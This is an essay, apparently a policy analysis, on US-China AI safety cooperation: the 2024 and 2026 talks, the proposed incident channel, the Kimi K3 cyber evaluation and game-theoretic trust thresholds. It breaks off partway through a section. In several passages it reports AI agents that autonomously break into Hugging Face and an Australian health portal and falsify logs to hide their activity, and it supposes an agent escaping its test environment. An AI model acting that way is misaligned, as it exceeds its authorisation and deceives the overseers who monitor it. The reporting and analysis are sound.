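# AI safety cooperation with China: when it is useful, and how far a partner's stated goals can be relied on

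## The question and the background it needs

AI safety cooperation between the United States and China is any arrangement in which the two governments, or their companies and researchers, try to limit the harm that advanced artificial intelligence could do. It could be as limited as a sentence in a joint statement or as extensive as engineers from both countries testing the same model together. The two countries develop the world's most advanced AI systems, and each can be harmed by the other's accidents and by criminals who obtain the other's technology. They also compete commercially and militarily to have the better systems.

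Suppose a Chinese laboratory discovers that a popular training method leaves models prone to ignore an instruction to stop, and it shares the finding with its American competitors. If the finding is sound, the Americans avoid an accident. But the laboratory wants to beat them, and its government may want AI for purposes that Americans reject, such as closer surveillance of its own citizens or a stronger army. So the Americans have to ask whether the warning is true and complete, and whether the laboratory would like them to lose three months checking it. A Chinese laboratory that received the same warning from an American competitor would have the same doubts.

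In November 2026, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, spoke of both cooperating with China on AI safety and staying ahead of it. On 10 November, he said that the two governments expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. On 20 November, after returning from a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent saw no conflict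 between the two positions. He said that a rule requiring a human to take part in any major military operation had "nothing to do with competition". That may be true of such a general rule, but it is less obvious for an exchange of testing methods, because the details that make the exchange useful can also help a competitor.

### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so which models qualify changes as better ones appear. The leading American developers mostly keep theirs closed, which means customers send requests to the company's servers and never get a copy of the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters (the "weights"), after which anyone can download, change and run the model, including people who want to remove its safeguards. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

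Scholars have not agreed on what cooperation, coordination and collaboration mean. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, offer usable definitions. Cooperation covers two things: coordination and collaboration. In coordination, parties acknowledge shared views or agree to pursue common goals separately and in parallel. In collaboration, they carry out one activity together. Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union reaffirmed a shared intent to develop and use AI for good, without taking on a joint task. Their example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes.

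Those two bodies, now called the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), worked together again in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents joint findings on Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. They gave the model 41 tasks built on real flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, and then a simulated attack on a corporate network with 32 steps and about 20 machines. In this case, two long-standing allies tested a Chinese model. A test run jointly by American and Chinese officials would be collaboration in the same sense, but both sides would have to do a good deal more to make it work.

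Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries. They also report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as American authors' most frequent foreign partner on AI safety, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. The two governments have worked together much less, and AI was first on the agenda of a meeting between their presidents in 2023.

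A stated goal is what a government, company or laboratory says it wants, as opposed to what its conduct shows. Xi stated a goal when he told an audience in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control". Verification means checking by technical or physical means that a specific claim is true. This is a narrow task. In an example from Bucknall and colleagues, the verifier is given a model and a dataset and must confirm or refute the claim that the developer trained the model on that dataset. Finding out from scratch what data went into a model is more open-ended. Inspectors might one day confirm how much computing a laboratory used for a training run, but they could not confirm in the same way why it wanted the model. Anyone who relies on a stated goal therefore needs other kinds of evidence for it.

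### The risks that officials discuss

Officials mostly talk about three groups of risk. One is misuse by criminals or terrorists. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Treasury officials named "security and threats from nonstate actors" as a subject for the two presidents. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution in Washington, writes in Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* that AI models could help such actors launch cyberattacks, strike critical infrastructure or develop biological weapons, and that both countries are possible targets.

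The test of Kimi K3 suggests how close this is for cyberattacks. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations, and it completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own, once someone directed it to and gave it access. Their simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is little evidence of how the model would perform against a well-defended target.

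The second group is malfunction, in which a system does harm that nobody intended. The most serious form is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside what its developers or operators authorised and they cannot readily stop it. In July 2026, OpenAI models tried on their own to break into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models for others to download. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that Hugging Face fended them off with real effort and the help of open-weight models. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, credits a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Xiao Qian is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing and uses the incident to argue for cooperation, so her account should be treated with some care. If she is right about the model, a Chinese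 company's published work helped to contain an American company's accident, and no agreement between the governments was needed.

The third group is military escalation, which can happen in two ways. Chan describes an arms race in which each side feels pressed to put AI into its forces quickly, at the expense of safety precautions and human oversight. Xiao describes an accident that looks like an attack. An AI system issues a false warning, misidentifies an object or takes an unintended action in another country's networks, and the other government retaliates because it has little time, little information and little trust in the other side.

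The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by scientists from many countries, groups the risks differently, into misuse, malfunction and "systemic risks". Xiao counts the protection of children and the effects of AI on jobs as systemic risks, and expects this to be the least politically sensitive category for the two governments. She may well be right, but success there would be little evidence that they could handle the dangers above.

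### Who acts on each side

The White House sets the US position. In June 2026 it issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum that made AI security part of national security policy. Trump agreed to the alert channel in September, but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The Treasury has led preparations for the talks with China. The Commerce Department administers the export controls on advanced chips. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, it further restricted China's access, including access to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent had publicly disagreed with Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, over such restrictions, but played down their differences after the summit. Yet the Treasury and the State Department helped to draft the November curbs,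 according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the office where American companies arrange government testing of their models. It would be a natural technical partner for any joint work with Chinese testers. But NIST also describes it as part of the effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", and the administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models and look for security weaknesses in them. The American models belong to private laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which compete with one another as well as with China.

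In China, the party leadership under Xi sets the direction, and he devoted one of the four parts of his July speech in Shanghai to AI safety. The foreign ministry speaks for the country abroad. The Cyberspace Administration regulates online services, including generative AI. The Ministry of Commerce responds to American trade measures, and in November it threatened countermeasures to the new chip curbs. State-backed institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory do research, but most of the best-known models come from companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai. These companies have commercial interests that no ministry shares. Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University, listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and was worth about $65 billion by July (CAISI, 2026).

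China and the United States each contain many actors with different goals, although the Chinese Communist Party can put more pressure on a Chinese company than a president can on an American one. A promise from the foreign ministry in Beijing does not determine what Moonshot will publish next month, just as Bessent's offer to share testing practices did not prevent the chip curbs of the following week. Xiao adds that both countries face a further difficulty because the people who best understand frontier risks work in companies and universities, while governments have the authority to handle a national crisis. She also faults Beijing for not saying publicly what it wants from the renewed dialogue, which leaves outsiders to guess its aims from the conduct of many separate bodies.

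### How close the competition is

American models lead, by a margin that depends on the measure. The firm Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. In late November 2026, the best public American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on this index, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives these scores and cautions that a recent change of method had pushed the Chinese models down slightly. It also cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. This is close to the average gap of seven months that Epoch AI found since 2023, during which the gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

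The lag looked shorter for open-weight models when only cyber skills were measured. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the British institute's finding that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. This analysis dates from July, before the November chip curbs.

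A single figure for the gap between Chinese and American models can mislead, because the gap depends on what is measured and who measures it. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported from Stanford University's AI Index that the two countries' top models were only 2.7% apart. In the test of Kimi K3 three months later, the Chinese model reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. CAISI, an American agency, put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind the leading American models, and its charts showed the gap widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that the Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly steady gap over the same period, and that CAISI probably had a political agenda.

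All of these estimates put the gap at months, which matters for cooperation. If the British figures hold, a dangerous skill that first appears in a closed American model will appear within a year in a model that anyone can download. Chinese developers will face the same accidents as American laboratories soon after them, and American companies will have to defend themselves against the models Chinese developers release.

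When does cooperation help a state that is also trying to outcompete its partner? Some exchanges reduce a danger to both sides and give away little, while others give away what the two are competing for. How should that state judge what its partner wants, when most of what it hears is stated goals from several speakers with different interests? And what can an agreement miss even if both governments fully comply, given that private companies build the models and anyone can download many of them?

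## Talks, warning channels, declarations and binding limits

A joint announcement on AI can commit two governments to a great deal or to almost nothing. To tell which, it helps to ask what new obligations each government has taken on and what happens if it doesn't meet them. Judged this way, cooperation between governments comes in four forms.

Talks require officials to attend and exchange views. Neither government has to change its conduct, and one that stops attending loses only some goodwill and whatever it would have learned. An incident channel is an agreed line for one government to warn the other of a serious AI incident, and both must keep someone ready to call and to answer. If one government fails to give warning, the other learns of the incident late and will probably trust the channel less, but it is not entitled to any remedy.

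In a declaration, governments publicly state a policy that each already holds. They take on no new work, and a government that drops the policy damages little besides its reputation. Under a binding limit, each party gives up something it would otherwise do, such as training a model above a certain size, on condition that the other gives it up too. If one breaks the limit, the other may stop complying or retaliate, so both need a way to detect violations.

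By early December 2026, the United States and China had held talks, promised a warning channel and made declarations, but had not agreed on any binding limit on AI.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to exchange views, but the delegations had come to discuss different things. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology official, and Seth Center of the State Department led a US team of technical experts. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the other delegation, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame this mismatch for the discussion's drift into politics and trade.

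The choice of delegates may have mattered less than MacCarthy and Schonander suggest. China's science ministry and its internet regulator also took part in a supporting role, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In that article's account, Beijing seemed to treat the talks as one pillar of a calmer relationship, as it had treated climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. More engineers in the Chinese delegation would not have removed that difference. MacCarthy and Schonander feared a similar choice of delegates in 2026 because of a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the party's seven-man top leadership, to the new talks.

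Xu and Yang (2024), in *Talks open window for cooperation*, reported for the state-owned China Daily that both sides called the Geneva meeting "constructive". But Asia Society notes that neither the channel nor the State Department post responsible for it survived the change of administration in Washington. An exchange of views can end this way without either government breaking a commitment.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". As MacCarthy and Schonander point out, neither government made its own policy depend on the other's in this declaration. The two sides negotiated when and where to announce the policy, but each would have followed it anyway. That explains why they could agree without inspections and why the declaration changed so little. It may still have been worth making,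 because military planners on each side could be a little more confident that the other would not hand the decision to a machine, and a later leader who wanted to do so would have to contradict a public statement.

### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, 2026

Official talks then stopped for two years. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of talks to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release the model publicly. Five weeks later, Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed that their governments would talk about AI.

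The two sides described this promise differently from the start. Bessent said they would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep nonstate actors from obtaining the models. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed the dialogue on 19 May. In the remarks reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance but did not mention nonstate actors or a protocol.

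The Washington summit, from 23 to 25 September, added the incident channel, and each government published its own account. The American wording below is from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and, for the line on terminology, in Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods*. The Chinese wording is from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

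| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" in place of "SI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
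| Warning line | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Terminology | Both agreed to say "super intelligence" for "applicable technologies" | No such item |

Most of the passage matches word for word, so officials probably worked from a common draft. They could also settle on a shared phrase when both wanted one. In May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described a relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity", and by September both governments had added "respect" before those words. They did not settle on a shared name for the technology.

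Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. He uses the term for AI in general, so the two texts probably cover the same systems. But researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems that far exceed people at nearly everything, and under that definition the American text would cover almost no incidents so far. "Applicable technologies" is also unclear, since somebody still has to decide which technologies apply. If the two governments ever argue over whether one of them should have reported an incident, either could use the difference in wording as an excuse.

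In his 10 November speech, Bessent still described the channel as one the two sides had agreed to establish, the same status it had in September. The Straits Times reported him as saying that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Like the Geneva talks, the exchange of testing practices he expected would be an exchange of views, though a more technical one.

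Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). In China's account, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The two sides also agreed to map out an action plan for their overall relationship (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). In a speech to the regional summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

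Bessent made his claim of a military agreement the next day, in a television interview. AsiaOne quoted two versions he gave of it, one that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and another that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The narrower version would leave out many decisions, such as which target to strike once an operation is under way.

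China's account does not confirm either version. Xi's remark about human control was general and nearly repeated what he had said in Shanghai in July, so it is weak evidence of a new understanding about weapons. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, since the policy fits what both governments have said before. For now, the agreement is at most a declaration made by the American side alone.

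The understanding is also vaguer than the Lima statement, in which Biden and Xi spoke of human control over one decision, the use of nuclear weapons. Bessent spoke of humans being "involved", which would also describe an officer who approves a machine's recommendation after a two-second glance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. He warned that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Nine days after the summit, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

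Whether the November round of the dialogue took place depends on what the governments meant by it. The Korea Times thought that the "next exchange" probably referred to the meeting between Trump and Xi, which did take place. If the governments meant a separate session of officials, none had been publicly reported by early December. Other bodies did meet in November. The new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November. The two militaries' working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and their maritime safety group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Since both governments publicise such meetings, the lack of any report of an AI session suggests that the officials had not met, though they could have met privately.

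In September, China announced that the US and Chinese militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". They were still working on it in November, and differing views within the US administration had slowed progress, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

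### What the incident channel needs

Suppose an AI agent being tested at a Chinese laboratory escapes its test environment and starts probing the networks of American hospitals. Before a warning channel can help, the laboratory has to tell its government, and an official has to decide that the incident is serious enough to pass on. That official has to know which details they may share, and has to reach an American counterpart who understands the message and can act on it.

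Paul Triolo, who advises on Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. He said this after the September summit, so he evidently thought the existing rules were not enough. Without such a requirement, a government can pass on only what companies choose to disclose and what its own agencies discover.

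The two governments also need to agree on a threshold for using the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that when they announced the channel, it was unclear which incidents would trigger it or what each side would tell the other. Specialists have suggested quite different triggers. Triolo thinks a likely one is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the governments would probably focus on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close.

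The choice of test would probably have decided whether Washington had to tell Beijing about July's attack on Hugging Face. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models penetrated the platform and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to the Reuters account that VOA cites. Triolo's test would have required Washington to report the attack, even though the developer and the target were both American companies. Chan's test probably would not have, because the attack shut down nothing comparable to a hospital. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data. Triolo's definition would not cover that breach, because the target was in a third country.

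It is unclear which threshold is better. A low one would produce more warnings that let the other side fix the same weakness before anyone is hurt. But it would also oblige each government to report embarrassing failures to its main rival every few weeks, and officials would soon find reasons to leave cases out. Chan's threshold requires less and is easier to keep to, but the other side would hear nothing until the harm is serious.

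Each government would also need an office to run the line, and public reports name none on either side. Triolo expects the line to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps within the existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. CAISI would be a natural choice on the American side. Bessent has led the negotiations over the channel, but a finance ministry is poorly suited to running a technical line that may need an answer at any hour. China's candidates include the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders, so each office would also need a fast way to contact its own leader.

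The rule on sensitive details may be the hardest to write. To block the escaped agent, the Americans would want to know which flaws it exploits, what it was trained to do and how the laboratory lost track of it. A competitor would also learn something from each answer about the laboratory's best model or weakest defences. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that whether it lasts depends on how the two sides protect such information. They have published no rule on this.

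So in early December none of the four parts was visibly in place. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, the two governments were still expected to settle the channel's details "in the coming days", according to *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* in the Brazilian magazine Veja.

### The unanswered call of 2023

Even an established channel can fail if one side does not answer. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, Lloyd Austin, then the US Secretary of Defense, tried to reach his counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, the two countries' line for military crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, thinks an AI hotline could go unused in the same way if an incident is politically sensitive.

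The 2023 balloon incident resembles only some of the AI incidents the channel might have to handle. In 2023 the Americans were calling to ask about something China had reason to find embarrassing. The AI equivalent would be an American official who finds a Chinese agent in a power company's network and calls Beijing for an explanation. The Chinese official receiving the call may not know what happened, and anything he says could turn out to be wrong or count as an admission, so he may well prefer not to answer. In the case of the escaped agent, the Chinese side makes the call. It wants the Americans to know that the intrusion is an accident before they mistake it for an attack, and the Americans have good reason to listen. The channel should therefore work best when the government responsible for an accident calls first, though the balloon incident is little evidence of whether that government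 would choose to.

Politics can also interrupt contact altogether, for reasons unrelated to the subject of the talks. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended several military and law enforcement dialogues and talks on climate change. Kimmel also cites earlier suspensions, such as those after the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade and the collision between an American surveillance plane and a Chinese jet.

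One proposed remedy is to meet regularly, so that the people on the line already know each other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue for a "habit of talking". Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing dialogue modeled on the military maritime agreement, under which the two navies review unsafe encounters. They think the two countries can keep such talks going when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both see some practical or strategic value in them. The maritime group's record in 2026 supports this view. It met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai in November, the same week the new chip curbs came out. But relations between the two presidents were unusually warm in 2026, and a government can still suspend regular meetings to make a point.

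### How much to ask for

American specialists disagree about whether the talks should aim for more than this. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts to meet regularly, without bargaining. The experts would discuss a short list of risks: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors serious enough to damage critical infrastructure. They would compare their methods for testing models before release and for keeping them under control. They would also promise to contact each other between meetings about anything urgent. The two governments announced a similar channel two months later.

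MacCarthy and Schonander take their framework from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who speaks of "parallel" discussions and actions. Each government tells the other what it has learned and then does what it thinks right at home. Neither adopts a safety measure only because the other has agreed to do the same or made another concession. They would also keep export controls, Chinese access to American models and the future of open-weight models out of the talks. They argue that if Washington used the talks to press China to restrict its open models, Beijing would see an attempt to weaken Chinese companies using safety as a pretext.

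MacCarthy and Schonander's best evidence is the Lima statement, which the two presidents reached without trading anything. But Lima also shows the limits of parallel action, in which neither government makes its steps conditional on the other's. It works only for measures that each would take alone. Suppose both governments would like their laboratories to test each new model for three more months, but each fears losing customers to the other in the meantime. Each might accept the delay if the other did, but parallel action rules out that condition. MacCarthy and Schonander allow that red lines and restrictions on releases might follow once trust has grown, yet they also say that the talks should not aim at a treaty or even at shared norms. It is hard to see how talks without those aims would lead to red lines or release restrictions.

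Triolo thinks the dialogue could go further and become a "crisis management mechanism" in which the governments agree on red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. Unless crossing them had consequences, these red lines would only be declarations. Some would be easy to accept. Neither government wants terrorists to have biological weapons, for example. A line on model theft would be much harder to accept, because American companies have the more valuable models and it would therefore restrain China more. The two governments also made a promise against commercial hacking in 2015, and it did not last.

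Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, is the only one of the three who asks for binding limits. He wants agreements that would probably constrain China's development of AI and place "modest constraints" on American capabilities. He would also tighten export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible, and would leave the controls out of the safety talks. He thinks even escalating them would not "preclude" cooperation on safety.

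The events of November support him on one point, since Xi still called for more coordination on AI risks three days after the new chip curbs. So export controls did not stop China from talking, at least that week. Getting China to accept limits would be harder. Beijing would have to restrain its own development while Washington worked to keep it behind, and it could reasonably conclude that the limits were meant to keep it in second place permanently. Kimmel similarly expects China to suspect containment if both countries are asked to declare their computing power and pause training by 2029, and to resist the openness that such a deal requires. He compares this with nuclear weapons, where China appears to be racing towards parity instead of negotiating from a weaker position. The September texts fit that comparison. The White House recorded that Trump had argued for arms control talks with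 China and Russia, but China's list of outcomes left this out.

Washington is no readier than Beijing to accept limits, since Trump is reluctant to add guardrails. After the September summit, McGuire said its modest results may be close to the most the relationship can bear at present, VOA reported. One reason he gave is that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. His binding limits are therefore better read as a goal for later than as a forecast.

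Kimmel asked thirteen specialists how feasible talks on twelve topics would be. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China. The other six worked on AI safety and mostly knew China through Track II dialogues, which are talks between experts who do not negotiate for their governments. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The AI safety group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. The survey is weak evidence because it covered so few people, mostly found through one man's contacts, and each group has reasons for its outlook. Still, the former officials have seen how such talks go, and their caution fits the record since 2024.

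MacCarthy and Schonander are probably right, then, about what the two governments can manage in the next year or so. But Kimmel's account of the critics points to a weakness in their approach. Both governments may want to be seen talking while intending to do nothing, and if neither has promised anything, nobody can accuse them of breaking a promise. Observers could instead look for small, concrete signs, such as one government telling the other about a real incident, or one side's laboratories adopting a test after hearing about it. As of early December, neither government had publicly reported any such sign.

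## When rivals gain from cooperating

Two governments that distrust each other can both gain from working together on AI safety if four things are true:

1. Some of the harm that AI systems can do crosses borders.
2. Each country loses when such harm starts in the other.
3. Neither country can prevent it alone.
4. Cooperating removes more risk than it adds.

The last of these depends on what a rival could learn or damage during the work, which varies by project. The other three are more general. Xiao (2026) gives a Chinese version of them in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, writing that the most serious risks cross borders, that neither country benefits from them, and that some are too large for any country to handle alone.

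### Testing the case for wanting a rival's help

Most harm from AI probably stays in the country where it occurs. A biased hiring system in Ohio harms job applicants there, and a chatbot that gives bad medical advice in Chengdu harms its local users. The two governments could usefully compare notes on such harms, but neither has much at stake in the other's success. Xiao's list of cross-border risks also includes large-scale disinformation, which one government may be spreading in the other country on purpose. Both governments would therefore want to stop only some of the harms that cross borders. For example, an AI agent from an American laboratory has already breached a government portal in Australia, and a pathogen designed with a model's help would spread regardless of where the model came from.

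A sceptic could accept this and still doubt that each country loses from the other's accidents. If a failed training run set a Beijing laboratory back six months, its American competitors would gain customers. Governments that compete for power also care about their relative position, so some officials might welcome a disaster that hurt the other country twice as much as their own.

That is a good reason not to expect rivals to help each other avoid ordinary setbacks. It is much less convincing for an epidemic or an attack that spreads through shared software, because nobody can know beforehand which country will suffer more. Even a small accident could seriously harm both countries if one government mistook it for a deliberate attack and retaliated.

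The claim that neither country can prevent these harms alone is the easiest to dispute. The United States could repair its own software, protect its own hospitals and slow China down by withholding chips. But Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a prominent supporter of chip restrictions, doesn't think they are enough. In an essay published on 12 September 2026, he called for the restrictions to continue because a Chinese lead in AI would be a "grave danger". He also argued for slowing AI development worldwide, and wrote that this "will require cooperation with China" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*).

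Three days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that no country or enterprise could develop effective solutions alone (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026). He and Amodei agree on this, but each draws the conclusion that suits him. Guo wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, which China would surely prefer to rules drafted by American companies.

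The US government can make American hospitals harder to attack, but it can't make a company in Beijing test a model before publishing the weights, or recall the copies afterwards. The Chinese government has just as little power over how OpenAI supervises its agents. Home defences reduce the damage without removing the source, so each country can lower the risk somewhat alone, and further or more cheaply with the other's help. The size of that extra reduction matters a great deal. If home defences could remove nine tenths of the danger, cooperation could only reduce the last tenth, and even a modest leak of sensitive knowledge might do more harm than cooperation prevented.

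Rivals have found cooperation worthwhile before. Bucknall and colleagues cite American and Chinese agreements to combat money laundering through cryptocurrency, a crime that neither country could police alone. They also cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which members let each other's unarmed surveillance aircraft fly over their territory to reduce fears of a surprise. Rivals may also cooperate to share costs, they write, as Russia and the United States do on the International Space Station. That reason hardly applies to AI safety, since the United States and China can each afford their own research.

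### How much trust it takes

Even if both countries would gain from cooperating, each has to worry that the other won't do its part. In a simple example of this problem, two countries each choose whether to race or to restrain themselves by holding back a new AI system until it has passed long safety tests. The table shows the results for one country, using invented numbers where higher is better. The other country faces the same table.

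| | Partner restrains | Partner races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

If both countries show restraint, both are safe and neither falls behind, so each gets 4. If both race, neither gets ahead and each runs a higher risk of an accident, so each gets 2. A country that shows restraint alone falls behind and is still exposed to the other's accidents, so it gets 0. A country that races alone gains a lead, but its hurried system may fail, so it gets 3, less than if both had shown restraint.

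Let *p* be the probability that the partner restrains. Restraint is worth 4*p* on average, because it yields 4 if the partner restrains and nothing otherwise. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is worth more only when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be above 2/3.

A government that is 60% sure its partner will hold back should therefore race, since racing is worth 2.6 to it and restraint only 2.4, even though both countries would be better off if both held back. The partner is making the same calculation, and each government has more reason to doubt the other because it knows the other has doubts too.

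Now suppose that the payoff for racing alone is 5 instead of 3, because the winner gains a lasting advantage that outweighs the danger. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, and restraint would do better only if *p* were above 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a government that was certain of its partner's restraint would race, because it would get 5 instead of 4, so better evidence about the partner's intentions would not help. The two countries would have to change the payoffs, for example by agreeing on a penalty of 2 points for racing alone, and they would need a way to detect violations. The penalty would restore the original table, in which a government does better by holding back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its partner will too.

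In the third case, each country has found a flaw in a common training method and must decide whether to share the finding. If both share, each gets 4, and if neither does, each gets 2. A country that keeps its own finding while learning the other's gets 3, as in the original table. But a country that shares alone gets 1.8 instead of 0, because it has given away only a little and is still in the race. If the other country shares with probability *p*, sharing is worth 1.8 + 2.2*p* and keeping quiet is worth 2 + *p*. Sharing is therefore better when *p* is above 1/6, so a government should still share if it expects to get nothing back four times out of five.

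All three results follow from one rule. A country should cooperate when the odds that its partner will cooperate exceed the loss from being let down divided by the gain from cooperating with a willing partner. In the first case the loss is 2 and the gain is 1, so the odds must be better than two to one. In the sharing case the loss is only 0.2, so the odds need only be better than one to five. When racing alone yields 5, a country gains nothing by cooperating even with a willing partner, so it should not cooperate at any odds.

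Distrust therefore rules out only some forms of cooperation. Governments that can't do much about their distrust can still choose projects in which being let down would do them little harm. In the example each country chooses only once, whereas real governments deal with each other for years. A government that gets nothing in return can stop sharing, which makes the first attempt less risky. But it can't easily stop a rival from using a lead the rival has already gained.

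### The nuclear locks

If a country that shared alone got 2.5, it would do better than if neither country shared. Sharing would then be the better choice whatever its partner did, so the country would not need to trust its partner.

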